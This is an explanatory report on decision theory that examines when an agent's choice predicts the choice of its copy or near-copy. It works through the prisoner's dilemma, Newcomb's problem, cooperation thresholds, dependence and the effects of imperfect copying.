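# How copies diverge over time, and when one copy's choice still predicts the other's

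## What it means to reason from a copy

In decision theory, reasoning from a copy means using one's own choice to predict that of a duplicate who faces the same decision. An agent that reasons this way may cooperate with its duplicate in a situation where it would have cheated a stranger. Philosophers have argued about whether it should since at least 1969, when Robert Nozick described a dilemma between twins.

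The usual setting is the prisoner's dilemma, a two-player game in which each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do worse if both defect than if both cooperate. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) recounts that Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher of the RAND Corporation had two colleagues play such a game a hundred times in early 1950, and that the mathematician Albert Tucker supplied the story about two prisoners and a prosecutor. In this report, the original is the agent that someone copies, the copy is the agent that results, and a near-copy is a copy that differs from the original in some respect.

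### The exact copy

The clearest case starts with a deterministic computer program, the original, whose goal is to get money for itself and which gives no weight to copies of itself. Somebody duplicates it perfectly, puts the duplicate far away, and gives both programs identical inputs: the same simulated room, whiteboard, markers, and two buttons. One button sends a million dollars to the other program (cooperating), and the other gives a thousand dollars to the program that presses it (defecting). No signal can pass between them before both have chosen. The original's payoffs are as follows.

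| | Copy cooperates | Copy defects |
|---|---|---|
| Original cooperates | R = $1,000,000 | S = $0 |
| Original defects | T = $1,001,000 | P = $1,000 |

In the standard notation, T (temptation) is the payoff for defecting alone, R (reward) for mutual cooperation, P (punishment) for mutual defection, and S (sucker's payoff) for cooperating alone. A game is a prisoner's dilemma when T > R > P > S.

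Of the four outcomes in the table, only R and P can occur. A deterministic program's current state and input determine its next state. The two programs start in the same state and receive the same input at each step, so their states match through the step at which they press a button. Barring a hardware fault, one therefore cannot cooperate while the other defects.

The original cannot make its choice differ from its copy's by being unpredictable. If it follows a long, whimsical chain of thought or uses a pseudo-random number generator, the copy follows the same chain and draws the same number from the same seed. The original's deliberation does settle which of the two options they both choose.

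The example uses a program because probably only programs allow this kind of exactness. Neal (2026), in *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, points out that engineers build digital computers so that their states can be duplicated, despite any quantum effects in the hardware. If the program's surroundings are also artificial, with no video feed from the outside world, a second run will reproduce the first. The no-cloning theorem of quantum physics rules out making a perfect duplicate of a human being without disturbing the original.

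The argument for defecting compares the original's payoffs under each choice the copy could make. If the copy cooperates, the original gets R by cooperating and T by defecting, and T is larger. If the copy defects, the original gets S by cooperating and P by defecting, and P is larger. Either way, defecting pays exactly $1,000 more at these stakes, so game theorists say that it strictly dominates cooperating. The player needs to know only its own payoffs to use this argument. The argument does not depend on the other player being a copy, and the dispute is over whether leaving that fact out is justified.

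### Three decision theories

Under *causal decision theory* (CDT), an agent chooses the act with the best expected effects and ignores what the act is merely evidence of. Suppose the original starts out 1% confident that the copy will cooperate. Its choice has no effect on the copy, so it holds that 1% fixed while it compares the buttons. The expected payoff is $10,000 for cooperating and $11,000 for defecting. Defecting is worth $1,000 more whatever the starting probability, so the original defects. The copy reasons the same way, and each program ends up with $1,000.

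Under *evidential decision theory* (EDT), an agent chooses the act whose performance would be the best news about how things will turn out. It weighs the payoffs by the probability of the copy's choice given its own:

- cooperating is worth Pr(copy cooperates | original cooperates) × R + Pr(copy defects | original cooperates) × S;
- defecting is worth Pr(copy cooperates | original defects) × T + Pr(copy defects | original defects) × P.

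An exact copy matches the original's choice with probability 1, so the original only has to compare R, the payoff if both cooperate, with P, the payoff if both defect. R is a million and P is a thousand, so the original cooperates.

Sjölander (2026), in *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory*, expresses the difference between EDT and CDT in statistical notation. An EDT agent maximises E(U | A = a), the expected utility given that the agent in fact performs act a. A CDT agent maximises E(U(a)), the expected utility if an outside intervention set the act to a. Such an intervention on the original would not affect the copy, so a CDT agent can treat the copy's choice as fixed.

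Yudkowsky and Soares proposed a newer theory, *functional decision theory* (FDT), in *Functional Decision Theory* (2017). An FDT agent chooses as if it were setting the output of its decision procedure everywhere that procedure runs. They give the analogy of two calculators on opposite sides of the globe, both working out 6288 + 1048. Anyone who sees one display 7336 can be fairly sure the other will too, even if their designs differ and neither affects the other, because the same sum determines both results. Likewise, the original and its copy share a decision procedure, so they will both cooperate or both defect. Mutual cooperation is better for the original, so it cooperates.

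EDT and FDT agree here for different reasons, but they give different advice in the smoking lesion problem. Suppose smoking is harmless, and an arterial lesion both makes people love smoking and almost always gives them lung cancer. On the standard reading of EDT, an agent who enjoys smoking should abstain, because abstaining is evidence of having no lesion. (Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledge that some refined versions of EDT avoid this result.) A follower of CDT smokes, and so does a follower of FDT, since the lesion doesn't run anyone's decision procedure or depend on its output. So FDT requires the original and copy to be computing the same thing, not merely to be correlated. The theory does not yet specify how similar the computations must be, and Levinstein and Soares (2020), in *Cheating Death in Damascus*, concede that a full version will need a notion of similarity between algorithms.

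### Newcomb's problem and Lewis's replicas

The same split appears in Newcomb's problem, which Nozick introduced to philosophers in 1969 and credited to the physicist William Newcomb. A chooser faces two boxes. A transparent one holds $1,000, and an opaque one holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. The chooser may take either the opaque box alone or both boxes. A reliable predictor has already put the million in the opaque box if it predicted that the chooser would take only that box, and has left the box empty otherwise.

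If the predictor is right 99% of the time, taking one box has an evidential expected value of $990,000 and taking both has one of $11,000, so a follower of EDT takes one. A follower of FDT also takes one, because they regard the predictor's model of the chooser as a second computation of the chooser's decision procedure. A follower of CDT takes both, reasoning that the money is already there or not. The encyclopedia article *Newcomb's problem* cites a 2020 survey in which 39.0% of professional philosophers chose both boxes and 31.2% chose one.

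In *Prisoners' Dilemma Is a Newcomb Problem*, David Lewis (1979) argued that a prisoner's dilemma is two Newcomb problems side by side, one for each player. His version of the dilemma has the payoffs in the table above. In both puzzles, he observed, the chooser can take or leave a thousand dollars and may also receive a million, but nothing the chooser does now affects whether the million arrives. The puzzles seem to differ only in what decides the million. It arrives in Newcomb's problem if and only if someone predicted that the chooser would leave the thousand, and in the prisoner's dilemma if and only if the other prisoner leaves his own thousand.

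Lewis closes the gap by removing unnecessary requirements from the Newcomb condition. The prediction doesn't have to come before the choice. Making it early is just one way to ensure that the chooser can't influence it, which is the actual requirement. Nobody even has to make a prediction. It is enough that the million depends on the outcome of some process, and that this outcome could have warranted a prediction. For example, a computer could send a pulse to a machine that dispenses the money, with no one watching.

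Lewis thought the best way to predict a choice is simulation, which means putting a replica of the chooser in a replica of the predicament and seeing whether it takes its thousand. The most readily available replica is another person in the same predicament, such as the fellow prisoner. Using that person as the replica turns the Newcomb condition into the prisoner's dilemma condition.

Lewis allowed for many sorts of replica, from an atom-for-atom duplicate to a working scale model, a pattern of bits in a computer or beads on an abacus. He also allowed replicas to vary in reliability. A replica that matches the chooser in every respect relevant to the decision predicts better than one that doesn't, but a poor replica still has some predictive power. At these stakes, EDT and CDT recommend different choices even when the replica is only slightly better than chance, so the conflict arises with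 imperfect copies as well as with perfect ones, which are rare.

Some philosophers deny that the prisoner's dilemma is equivalent to Newcomb's problem. According to Neal, José Luis Bermúdez objects that a player in a true prisoner's dilemma has by definition no knowledge of the other's choice, whereas in Newcomb's problem the act and the prediction are probabilistically linked. Neal dismisses this as a quarrel over terms because it leaves open what either player should do. His own, more substantial doubt is that Newcomb's predictor makes a prediction about one individual, and a fellow prisoner does not. If Sue, an embezzler, is a fair simulation of her accomplice Alice, she is an equally fair simulation of Mary or any other embezzler of the type. Neal concludes that the dilemma is closer to a variant of Newcomb's problem in which the million depends on what most people of the chooser's kind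 do, and he recommends defecting. That description seems right for strangers of a similar background, but it applies much less to copies, because a duplicate of the original's program simulates that program in particular, including its private memories and its habits of second-guessing itself.

Lewis thought it rational to defect "no matter how much alike the two partners may be", even when both feel sure of making the same choice. He relied on a counterfactual form of the dominance argument. The other prisoner will take his thousand or leave it regardless of what the chooser does, so the chooser gains a thousand by taking his own. Lewis accepted that those who cooperate with like-minded partners usually come away with the million, but he denied that this gives anyone a reason to cooperate.

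The most direct reply comes from Leslie (1991), in *Ensuring Two Bird Deaths With One Throw*. He imagines sitting opposite a computer replica so faithful that its screen looks like a mirror. When he bites his tongue while waving his arms anticlockwise, the replica does the same. He has two buttons in front of him. If he and the replica both press the same one, the first is worth a thousand minutes of freedom and the second a million. Leslie grants that his hand does not cause the replica's hand to move. But he can ensure that it moves by moving his own, and he thinks ensuring is as good as causing for getting things done.

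To show where the dominance argument fails, he replaces the replica with an actor who watches him and imitates him almost without error. His choice now causes the actor's, and everyone agrees that pressing the thousand-minute button would be foolish. Yet that button still comes out ahead in each column of the four-cell table. The table alone therefore doesn't show which button to press, because the dominance argument works only if the choices are disconnected in the sense that matters.

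Lewis could accept everything said about the actor and still answer that causal connection is the sense that matters. This is the central disagreement, and the exact copy is the hardest case for his side. His comparison depends on what the original would have got by choosing otherwise while the copy's choice stayed the same. But two deterministic programs with identical inputs can't choose differently unless something else about the case changes too. The CDT agent's figure of $10,000 for cooperating has the same defect, since an original that cooperates can count on the full million. The objection is weaker for a near-copy, because its choice really can differ from the original's.

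In one version of Newcomb's problem, even a follower of CDT takes only the opaque box. Neal supposes that the predictor runs a conscious simulation of the chooser, who then cannot tell whether they are the person or the simulation. If they are the simulation, their choice causes the predictor to fill the opaque box or leave it empty. A million for the real person then outweighs the thousand, provided that the simulation cares about the real person. This argument does not work for the two programs, because each wants money only for itself, and whichever one it is, its own button never causes its own million to arrive.

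On Lewis's view, the quality of a copy doesn't affect what you should do. It does matter if you treat your choice as evidence of the copy's choice, as EDT does, or treat both choices as results of the same procedure, as FDT does.

### State difference and choice difference

Agents can differ in two ways that are easy to confuse. A *state difference* is any difference in two agents' memory, body, hardware, values or surroundings. A *choice difference* is a difference in what they choose in the decision at hand.

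If the original wears a blue hat and the copy wears a red one, their states differ, but both will still press the same button unless the hats affect their reasoning. Two calculators can differ far more than this and still give the same answer to a sum.

Copies can also choose differently without any prior difference in state, though such cases are a little more contrived. Suppose two exact copies each decide to cooperate if their own Geiger counter clicks within the next second and to defect if it doesn't. Radioactive decay is random, so one counter may click while the other doesn't, and the copies will then act differently even though they were identical when they adopted the rule. Their states differ afterwards, since only one has heard a click. Lewis noted in a footnote that partners who are alike in tending to choose at random may be too unreliable as guides to each other for the theories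 to conflict.

The size of a difference in state also doesn't reliably predict its effects. Neal remarks that someone's decision about the boxes might depend on whether a particular memory surfaces, or whether a pencil lead breaks during a calculation. A simulation that gets one such detail wrong could make the opposite choice, while a replica made of abacus beads would make the same choice if it tracked the right features.

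The decision depends on how often the choices match. Leslie compares two computers that each fail to match his choices 8% of the time, one because its electricity supply is irregular and the other because its model of him is crude. He sees no significant difference between them for his own choice. The cause of a mismatch still matters for estimating how often mismatches will occur. An original and its copy can differ in state for three reasons: how the copy was made, the surroundings each agent is in, and the time that passes before they choose.

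## How much agreement the payoffs require

A near-copy, unlike an exact one, may fail to match the original, so all four outcomes are possible. Let q_C be the probability that the copy cooperates given that the original cooperates, and q_D the probability that the copy cooperates given that the original defects. A follower of EDT should cooperate if

q_C·R + (1 − q_C)·S > q_D·T + (1 − q_D)·P.

The left side is the expected payoff of cooperating, and the right side is the expected payoff of defecting. An agent who follows CDT uses the same probability on both sides and always defects, so the thresholds below apply only to agents who treat their own choice as evidence about the other copy's.

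### The symmetric threshold

Suppose the copy is equally likely to match the original whichever button the original presses, and call that probability p. A copy that matches a cooperating original cooperates, so q_C = p. A copy that fails to match a defecting original also cooperates, so q_D = 1 − p. The condition becomes

p·R + (1 − p)·S > (1 − p)·T + p·P,

which rearranges to p·(R − P) > (1 − p)·(T − S). Cooperating is better when p exceeds the threshold

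p* = (T − S) / ((T − S) + (R − P)).

R − P is what the original gains if both agents cooperate instead of both defecting. T − S is the gap between exploiting the copy and being exploited by it. In a prisoner's dilemma, T − S is always larger than R − P, so the threshold is above one half. It is close to one half when R is nearly as good as T and P is nearly as bad as S, and close to 1 when mutual cooperation is hardly better than mutual defection.

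In the million-dollar game, T − S is $1,001,000 and R − P is $999,000, so the threshold is 1,001,000/2,000,000, or 0.5005. A copy that matches the original 501 times in a thousand is enough. Lewis got this figure from a shorter formula, (1 + r)/2, where r is the value of the thousand divided by the value of the million. Someone who needed the thousand badly enough to value it at a tenth of the million would need a copy that matches them more than 55% of the time.

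Few real dilemmas have such lopsided stakes. A common textbook version has T = 5, R = 3, P = 1 and S = 0. T − S is then 5 and R − P is 2, so the threshold is 5/7, or about 0.71. A 65% chance that the copy's choice matches would be more than enough to favor cooperating in Lewis's game, but in this one cooperating would have an expected payoff of 1.95 and defecting 2.40.

### Why the agreement rate can mislead

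The agreement rate is the probability that the original and the copy make the same choice. Estimating it from how often the two have matched in the past, and then comparing the estimate with 5/7, can give the wrong answer in either direction.

Suppose an original and its copy each cooperate with probability 0.9, using separate sources of randomness, and the original knows this. Both cooperate 81% of the time and both defect 1% of the time, so they agree 82% of the time, well above the threshold. But the original's choice gives it no evidence about the copy's draw, so q_C and q_D are both 0.9. Cooperating is worth 0.9 × 3 = 2.7, and defecting is worth 0.9 × 5 + 0.1 × 1 = 4.6.

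Putting 0.82 into the symmetric formula gives 2.46 for cooperating and 1.72 for defecting. That calculation assumes the copy would match a defecting original 82% of the time, when it would do so only 10% of the time. The overall match rate is high because the original seldom defects.

Habitual defectors are a more extreme case. If two agents each independently defect 99% of the time, they agree about 98% of the time. An original that knows this has an expected payoff of 0.03 if it cooperates and 1.04 if it defects.

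A low agreement rate can mislead too. A copy might always defect when the original defects, but cooperate only half the time when the original cooperates. If the original cooperates in 90% of decisions, the two agree in only 55%. Yet cooperating is worth 1.5 on average and defecting is worth 1, so a follower of EDT should cooperate.

These cases differ in their *dependence*, q_C − q_D, which is how much more likely the copy is to cooperate if the original cooperates than if it defects. Dependence is zero for the independent randomisers and the habitual defectors, and 0.5 in the last case. With zero dependence, EDT recommends defecting in every prisoner's dilemma, because both sides of the condition then use the same probability, as they do for CDT.

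Lewis avoided this problem by defining reliability as the average of the probability that the replica matches given that the chooser takes the thousand and the probability that it matches given that the chooser leaves it. For the independent randomisers, these are 0.1 and 0.9, so the average is 0.5, just below his threshold of 0.5005. His average always equals one half plus half the dependence, so his threshold requires a dependence above 0.001. When the agreement rate p is the same for both choices, dependence is 2p − 1, so an agreement rate of 5/7 means a dependence of 3/7.

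### Where dependence comes from

It matters that the original knows the 0.9 figure. Suppose instead that it thinks the programmers were equally likely to have set both programs to cooperate with probability 0.9 or with probability 0.1. The draws are still separate, and the two programs still agree 82% of the time, but the original's choice is now evidence about the shared setting. If it cooperates, the setting is probably 0.9, and q_C is 0.82. If it defects, the setting is probably 0.1, and q_D is 0.18. Dependence is 0.64, and cooperating is worth 2.46, compared with 1.72 for defecting.

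If the original then reads the setting in its source code, its own choice gives it no further evidence about the copy's choice, so it should defect whichever setting it finds. Decision theorists say that knowing the setting *screens off* one choice from the other.

*A Case for Cooperation*, an online essay, draws this structure as a causal diagram in which one common factor, such as upbringing or values, influences both players. Their choices are correlated for anyone who doesn't know that factor, but independent once it is known. The essay argues that people share so many influences that perfectly independent choices would be extremely improbable. That seems right, but a slight correlation is enough only where the threshold is low, as in Lewis's game. It would be much too weak in the 5/3/1/0 game.

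The essay also reports an objection from economics that a player who expects cooperation because they have decided to cooperate is engaging in motivated reasoning. This would be a fair objection to someone who adjusted their beliefs to suit their hopes. But a follower of EDT estimates both q_C and q_D before choosing, and must defect if the two are equal, even if they would like a cooperative partner.

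### Fischer's theory of perceived similarity

Ilan Fischer, a psychologist at the University of Haifa, uses the symmetric threshold in a theory of how people choose, called *subjective expected relative similarity*. On this theory, a player estimates the probability that the opponent will make the same choice, and cooperates if the estimate exceeds (T − S)/((T − S) + (R − P)). The opponent needn't be a copy. Strangers playing a single game form their estimates from what they can observe of each other's behaviour, attitudes and reasoning.

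In *The effect of similarity perceptions on human cooperation and confrontation*, Fischer and Savranevski (2023) tested the theory on 504 university students. Participants sat in pairs, side by side with a small curtain between them, and guessed whether each of twelve sequences of symbols recorded a basketball player's shots or the tosses of a coin. The experimenter kept the first six pairs of guesses hidden and displayed the other six on a board, so each participant could see how the other reasoned. The two then went to separate cubicles and played one game, once, for money. Each sealed their choice in an envelope and, before learning the outcome, marked on an unnumbered scale how closely the other's thinking resembled their own.

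Of the 504 participants, 140 played one of two versions of a prisoner's dilemma, both with T = 20, R = 16 and S = 1. With P = 4, the threshold was 0.61 and 73.6% of players cooperated. With P = 12, the threshold was 0.83 and 43.5% cooperated. Players who marked the upper half of the perceived similarity scale also cooperated more often (64.5%) than those who marked the lower half (46.8%).

Both results fit the theory, but neither gives it strong support. Fischer and Savranevski assigned the games at random, so the payoffs caused the difference between 73.6% and 43.5%. But the two versions differ only in P, and a player who never thought about similarity would also find defecting more attractive when it guaranteed 12 instead of 4. The similarity result is weaker evidence because the experiment didn't manipulate similarity, and participants rated it after choosing. Someone who has just cooperated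 may well prefer to think of their partner as like-minded. The ratings had some basis in what participants saw, since they correlated at 0.37 with the number of matching guesses, but feeling that someone thinks alike is not the same as estimating q_C and q_D.

For repeated games, the theory estimates similarity by the share of earlier rounds in which the players matched. If two habitual defectors have defected in every round, they have matched every time, so the rule implies that each should cooperate. Fischer and Savranevski accept this implication, at least for laboratory games where little is at stake. They cite repeated games from the 1960s in which pairs increasingly matched each other, mostly by both defecting, until mutual defection gave way to mutual cooperation. But players in a repeated game can see and respond to each other's moves, so cooperating now may cause cooperation later.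 This can't happen between two copies that choose only once and have no contact.

### When the copy follows or stays put

The symmetric formula assumes that a copy that doesn't match the original does the opposite. Often it is more natural to suppose that the copy has a default, and that the original wonders whether the copy will depart from it too. *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues, 2026) formalised this idea in a study of how language models respond to being told that another player is similar to them.

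In a *b-similarity equilibrium*, all players use the same strategy, and no player expects to gain by switching to another, assuming each other player will make the same switch with probability b and otherwise stay put. When b is 0, this is the ordinary Nash equilibrium, in which nobody gains by changing strategy alone. When b is 1, the others are exact copies, and the only equilibria are those in which everyone uses the strategy that has the highest payoff when all share it.

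In the 5/3/1/0 game, suppose both agents are set to defect, so each gets 1. If the original switches to cooperating, it gets 3 if the copy also switches, which happens with probability b, and 0 if the copy still defects. Switching therefore has an expected payoff of 3b, which is more than 1 when b is above 1/3.

Now suppose both are set to cooperate, which pays 3 each. If the original switches to defecting, it gets 1 if the copy follows and 5 if the copy keeps cooperating, or 5 − 4b on average. Mutual cooperation is stable when b is at least 1/2, because switching then pays no more than 3. *Strategic Behavior of Moralists and Altruists* (Alger and Weibull, 2017) gives general formulas for the two thresholds, (P − S)/(R − S) for leaving mutual defection and (T − R)/(T − P) for staying with mutual cooperation.

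These figures are much lower than 5/7, partly because they are in different units. The 5/7 is an agreement rate, whereas b is a dependence, equal to q_C − q_D. If the default is to defect, q_C = b and q_D = 0. If it is to cooperate, q_C = 1 and q_D = 1 − b. In the same units, the symmetric threshold is 5/7 − 2/7 = 3/7, which lies between the other two.

| What a copy that does not match does | q_C | q_D | Dependence needed (5/3/1/0) |
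|---|---|---|---|
| Defects, its default | b | 0 | 1/3 |
| The opposite of the original | p | 1 − p | 3/7 |
| Cooperates, its default | 1 | 1 − b | 1/2 |

The remaining differences come from the payoffs, which reduce the general condition to 3q_C − 4q_D > 1. When the copy cooperates instead of defecting, a cooperating original gains 3 and a defecting one gains 4. So the more likely the copy is to cooperate regardless of what the original does, the more the original can gain by exploiting it, and the more the copy's choice must depend on the original's to make cooperating worthwhile.

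When b is between 1/3 and 1/2, the original does better by departing from whichever default it expects. At b = 0.4, an original that expects mutual defection does better by cooperating (1.2 against 1), and one that expects mutual cooperation does better by defecting (3.4 against 3). So the advice depends on what the original thinks the copy would do by default, which can't be inferred from an agreement rate.

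This gap closes when the copy's cooperation is worth the same to the original whether the original cooperates or defects. This is true in Lewis's game, where the dependence needed is 0.001 throughout, and in the game that Kundu and colleagues mainly use (T = 3, R = 2, P = 1, S = 0), where the threshold for b is 1/2. When they increased the benefit that a cooperator gives the other player, keeping P and S the same, the threshold fell to 1/5 with T = 6 and R = 5, and to 1/10 with T = 11 and R = 10.

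A statement such as "the copy is 60% similar to you" is therefore too vague to act on. In the 3/2/1/0 game, it could mean that the copy matches your choice with probability 0.6 and otherwise defects. Cooperating is then worth 1.2 and defecting 1. If it means that the copy matches your choice with probability 0.6 and otherwise does the opposite, cooperating is still worth 1.2, but defecting is worth 1.8.

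### Partial switches

The thresholds of 1/3 and 1/2 assume that the original switches completely. The definition of a b-similarity equilibrium also allows partial switches, such as moving from never cooperating to cooperating 1% of the time. A copy that follows also cooperates 1% of the time but makes its own random draw, so the two almost never cooperate together.

If both agents are defecting and the original starts to cooperate occasionally, it loses P − S = 1 each time. When the copy cooperates, the original is nearly always defecting, so the original gains T − P = 4. The switch therefore raises the original's expected payoff once b exceeds 1/4. If both are cooperating and the original starts to defect occasionally, it gains T − R = 2 each time, but each defection by the copy lowers its payoff by R − S = 3, so mutual cooperation is stable only from b = 2/3. Between 1/4 and 2/3, each agent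 cooperates some of the time in equilibrium. At b = 1/2, for example, each cooperates with probability 2/3.

These wider bounds appeared earlier in evolutionary economics. Alger and Weibull's *Homo Moralis* (2013) described people who give some weight to their own payoff and some to the payoff they would get if the other player acted as they do. In a two-player game, the second weight enters the calculation exactly as b does, though it represents a moral concern rather than a probability.

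Alger and Weibull showed that when preferences are private, natural selection favours a weight equal to the *index of assortativity*. This index is the probability that someone of a given type meets that type, minus the probability that someone of the other type meets it, in the limit where one of the types is rare. It has the same form as dependence, with types in place of choices. For siblings who each inherit their values from a randomly chosen parent, the index is 1/2. Raw agreement would again be misleading, because if nearly everyone has the common type, most pairs match even when people meet at random.

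If the original must press one button or the other and cannot randomise separately from its copy, it cannot partially switch, so the relevant figures are 1/3 and 1/2.

### More than one copy

With more players, there are more copies that may fail to follow. Kundu and colleagues prove a limit on how much this can cost. Take any b-similarity equilibrium among n players, and compare a player's payoff with what they would get if everyone used the best shared strategy. The shortfall is at most

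(highest payoff − lowest payoff) × (1 − bⁿ⁻¹).

The proof starts with one player switching to the better strategy. With probability bⁿ⁻¹, all n − 1 others follow and the player gets the full benefit. Otherwise, the player loses at most the whole range of payoffs. Since switching can't be profitable in equilibrium, the equilibrium payoff must be at least as high as the worst-case expected payoff from switching.

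When b is close to 1, the limit grows roughly in proportion to the number of other players. At b = 0.95, it is 5% of the payoff range with one other player, about 10% with two, and 40% with ten. With a hundred others it exceeds 99%, so it guarantees almost nothing.

The actual loss can be much smaller. In a public goods game, each player keeps a unit of money or contributes it to a pool. The pool grows by a factor of, say, 1.5, and the players share it equally. With three players, contributing pays when b is above 1/2. With eleven, the threshold is 0.63, and it never exceeds 2/3 however many join. Each copy that follows adds its own unit to the pool whether or not the rest do, so a few failures cost little. A joint project that fails unless everyone takes part is far more fragile. At b = 0.95, the chance that ten copies all follow is only about 60%.

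That last figure, like the limit itself, assumes that whether one copy follows is independent of whether the others do. This may be too pessimistic for copies that come from the same process. If the only thing that could make any copy fail is a copying flaw that makes all ten fail, the chance that all ten follow is 95%, the same as for a single copy.

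## Imperfect copying and different surroundings

A copying flaw matters to the original only if it makes the copy choose differently. Estimating how often that happens requires some model of how different factors combine to produce a choice.

### A score for each agent

In *Metamagical Themas*, the AI researcher Douglas Hofstadter (1985) describes inviting twenty friends by letter to play one round of the 5/3/1/0 game for real money, each against all nineteen others at once. He supposed that a cluster of reasons, images and prejudices would push each friend towards one option or the other, and that the pushes would add up like forces. On this view, people are much alike inside but weigh the same considerations slightly differently.

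We can model this by giving each agent a score equal to everything pushing it towards cooperating minus everything pushing it towards defecting. An agent cooperates when its score is positive. Before deliberating, the original knows neither score. Suppose that, as far as it can tell, both follow a normal distribution (bell curve) around zero, with correlation ρ.

The agreement rate then follows from some geometry. Treat the copy's score as ρ times the original's score plus independent noise, scaled so that both scores have the same spread. Plot the original's score on one axis and the noise on the other, and the cloud of possibilities looks the same in every direction. One straight line through the centre divides the cases where the original cooperates from those where it defects, and a second line does the same for the copy. The angle between the lines has cosine ρ. The agents choose differently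 in the two wedges between the lines, which take up arccos(ρ)/π of the circle. The agreement rate is the rest:

1/2 + arcsin(ρ)/π.

| Correlation of scores (ρ) | Agreement rate | Value of cooperating (5/3/1/0) | Value of defecting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.955 | 2.86 | 1.18 |
| 0.9 | 0.856 | 2.57 | 1.57 |
| 0.62 | 0.714 | 2.14 | 2.14 |
| 0.5 | 0.667 | 2.00 | 2.33 |

Since the model treats cooperating and defecting alike, the symmetric threshold of 5/7 applies, and a fairly loose correlation of about ρ = 0.62 is enough to reach it. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (2015) calls it prudent to cooperate with an opponent guaranteed to match 90% of the time, which corresponds to ρ = 0.95. A textbook chapter, *Evidential and Causal Decision Theory*, describes a prisoner whose partner is 80% likely to match (ρ = 0.81). If both confess, each serves five years; if both stay silent, each serves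 one; if only one confesses, that prisoner goes free and the other serves eight. The expected sentence is then 2.4 years for staying silent and 4 for confessing. With these sentences, the break-even point is ρ = 0.5.

Agreement falls fastest when the copy is nearly perfect. Lowering ρ from 1 to 0.99 reduces agreement by 4.5 percentage points, while lowering it from 0.62 to 0.61 reduces agreement by about 0.4. So a copy can correlate almost perfectly with the original and still mismatch it more often than one would guess.

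Hofstadter's results can't be used to estimate ρ. Fourteen of his friends defected and six cooperated. Peter Denning cooperated, but his wife Dorothy defected. Two players picked at random from the twenty would have made the same choice 56% of the time, but any group that splits 14 to 6 gives that figure, whatever the connections between its members. Measuring ρ would require giving the same people many different dilemmas.

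### Damage, altered values and different hardware

Suppose a machine copies a brain but drops one neuron in every 100,000, at random. Nobody could trace what this does to a particular decision, but we can calculate how often the original and the copy would choose differently if the score is the sum of a huge number of small, unrelated contributions of similar size. If the copy lacks a random fraction f of these contributions, the correlation between the two scores is √(1 − f), and the agents choose differently with probability arcsin(√f)/π. They differ on about one decision in a thousand when one contribution in 100,000 is missing, and on about one in ten when a tenth are missing. The copy could lose 61% of the contributions before agreement fell to 5/7.

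A brain that had lost 61% of its neurons would not be deciding anything, so the formula stops applying well before that point. It also assumes that no single contribution can determine the choice, a poor assumption for many programs. One wrong bit may have no effect, or it may change "greater than" to "less than" in the line that compares two payoffs, making the copy do the opposite of the original. The formula also counts only what is missing at the moment of choice, not how much an early error may have grown by then.

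Damage may also shift the copy's score in one direction. Suppose the two scores would match exactly, except that copying lowers the copy's score by half a standard deviation. The copy then always defects when the original defects, and cooperates 62% of the time when the original cooperates. Cooperating is worth 1.85 and defecting 1. If copying instead raises the score by the same amount, the copy always cooperates when the original does, but also cooperates 38% of the time when the original defects. Cooperating is then worth 3 and defecting 2.53. The agreement rate is 81% in both cases. Cooperating stops being the better choice at a shift of 0.67 standard deviations if the copy has become more cooperative, and at 0.97 if it has become less so. The threshold is lower for a more cooperative copy because the original gains more by exploiting it.

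A change of values could easily cause such a shift, but it doesn't have to. For example, the original might want money to build flourishing communities, while the copy, altered by its makers, wants money to make paperclips. Neither cares about the other's project, so both face the same table of payoffs. If they decide by reasoning about that table, the difference in what they will buy doesn't affect their choice.

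The change does affect the choice if it alters the payoff table. A copy with an urgent use for the thousand dollars might value it at a tenth of the million, and Lewis's formula would then give it a threshold of 0.55, compared with the original's 0.5005. An agreement rate of 0.52 would justify cooperating for the original but not for the copy, so the two would choose differently even though both reasoned flawlessly. The original's payoffs could change as well. If it thinks paperclips are a harmful waste, it will also see sending the copy a million dollars as harmful, which lowers both R and S.

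Hardware probably matters least, provided that it runs the same computation. It would most likely affect the choice through speed. If both agents have one minute and the copy runs at half the original's speed, the copy must act on a score that it has only partly worked out. A participant in an online discussion, *Should you cooperate with your almost identical twin in the prisoner’s dilemma?*, suggests a rough test, which is to ask whether someone who can solve a certain maths problem in under ten seconds can be confident that their twin will solve it in under twenty. The same participant argues that what matters is similar reasoning, not physical likeness. The original does need to know whether the copy reasons similarly, but physical likeness is often the best evidence it will have.

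### Clear decisions and close ones

The further the original's score is from zero, the more the copy can differ from the original and still be likely to make the same choice. If the original's score is x standard deviations above zero, the copy cooperates with probability Φ(ρx/√(1 − ρ²)), where Φ(z) is the share of a normal population that lies less than z standard deviations above the average.

| Original's score | ρ = 0.5 | ρ = 0.9 | ρ = 0.99 |
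|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 (barely inclined to cooperate) | 0.52 | 0.58 | 0.76 |
| 1 | 0.72 | 0.98 | over 0.999 |
| 2 (strongly inclined) | 0.88 | over 0.999 | over 0.999 |

If the original only narrowly favours cooperating, even an excellent copy has a 24% chance of choosing differently, but if the original strongly favours it, a much less accurate copy will still cooperate. The participant who proposed the maths test also argues that someone who strongly prefers mutual cooperation can expect an almost identical twin to prefer it too, though perhaps slightly less strongly.

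Two agents agree more often when the answer is clear, but their choices become more dependent only if the original doesn't already know what the clear answer is. Suppose the agents' scores have a correlation of 0.5 and are centred two standard deviations above zero, and the original knows where they are centred. The agents agree 96% of the time. But the copy cooperates 98% of the time when the original cooperates and 82% of the time when it defects, so defecting has a higher expected payoff (4.29) than cooperating (2.94).

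Now suppose the original knows that both scores have the same centre, but thinks that centre is equally likely to be two above zero or two below. The agreement rate is again 96%, but this time the copy cooperates 96% of the time when the original cooperates and 4% of the time when the original defects. Cooperating is worth 2.89 and defecting is worth 1.15.

The second case resembles an unfinished calculation. Hofstadter describes a schoolgirl about to divide 507 by 13. She guesses that the answer is about 49, or perhaps 39. She also knows that if a boy at the other end of the country is doing the same division, he will get whatever she gets. Her answer is evidence about his because they share strong reasons for it, and she hasn't yet worked out what those reasons imply.

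### Hats, noise and a light

Surroundings affect the choice in the same way as construction does. Hats of different colours don't change either score unless an agent starts to reason about them. Random events in the two rooms, such as a draught or a buzzing fly, may add a little noise to each score. If separate disturbances of equal size act on both agents, ρ stays above 0.62 until the variance of each agent's disturbances reaches about 60% of the variance the two agents share, which is more than most rooms would cause.

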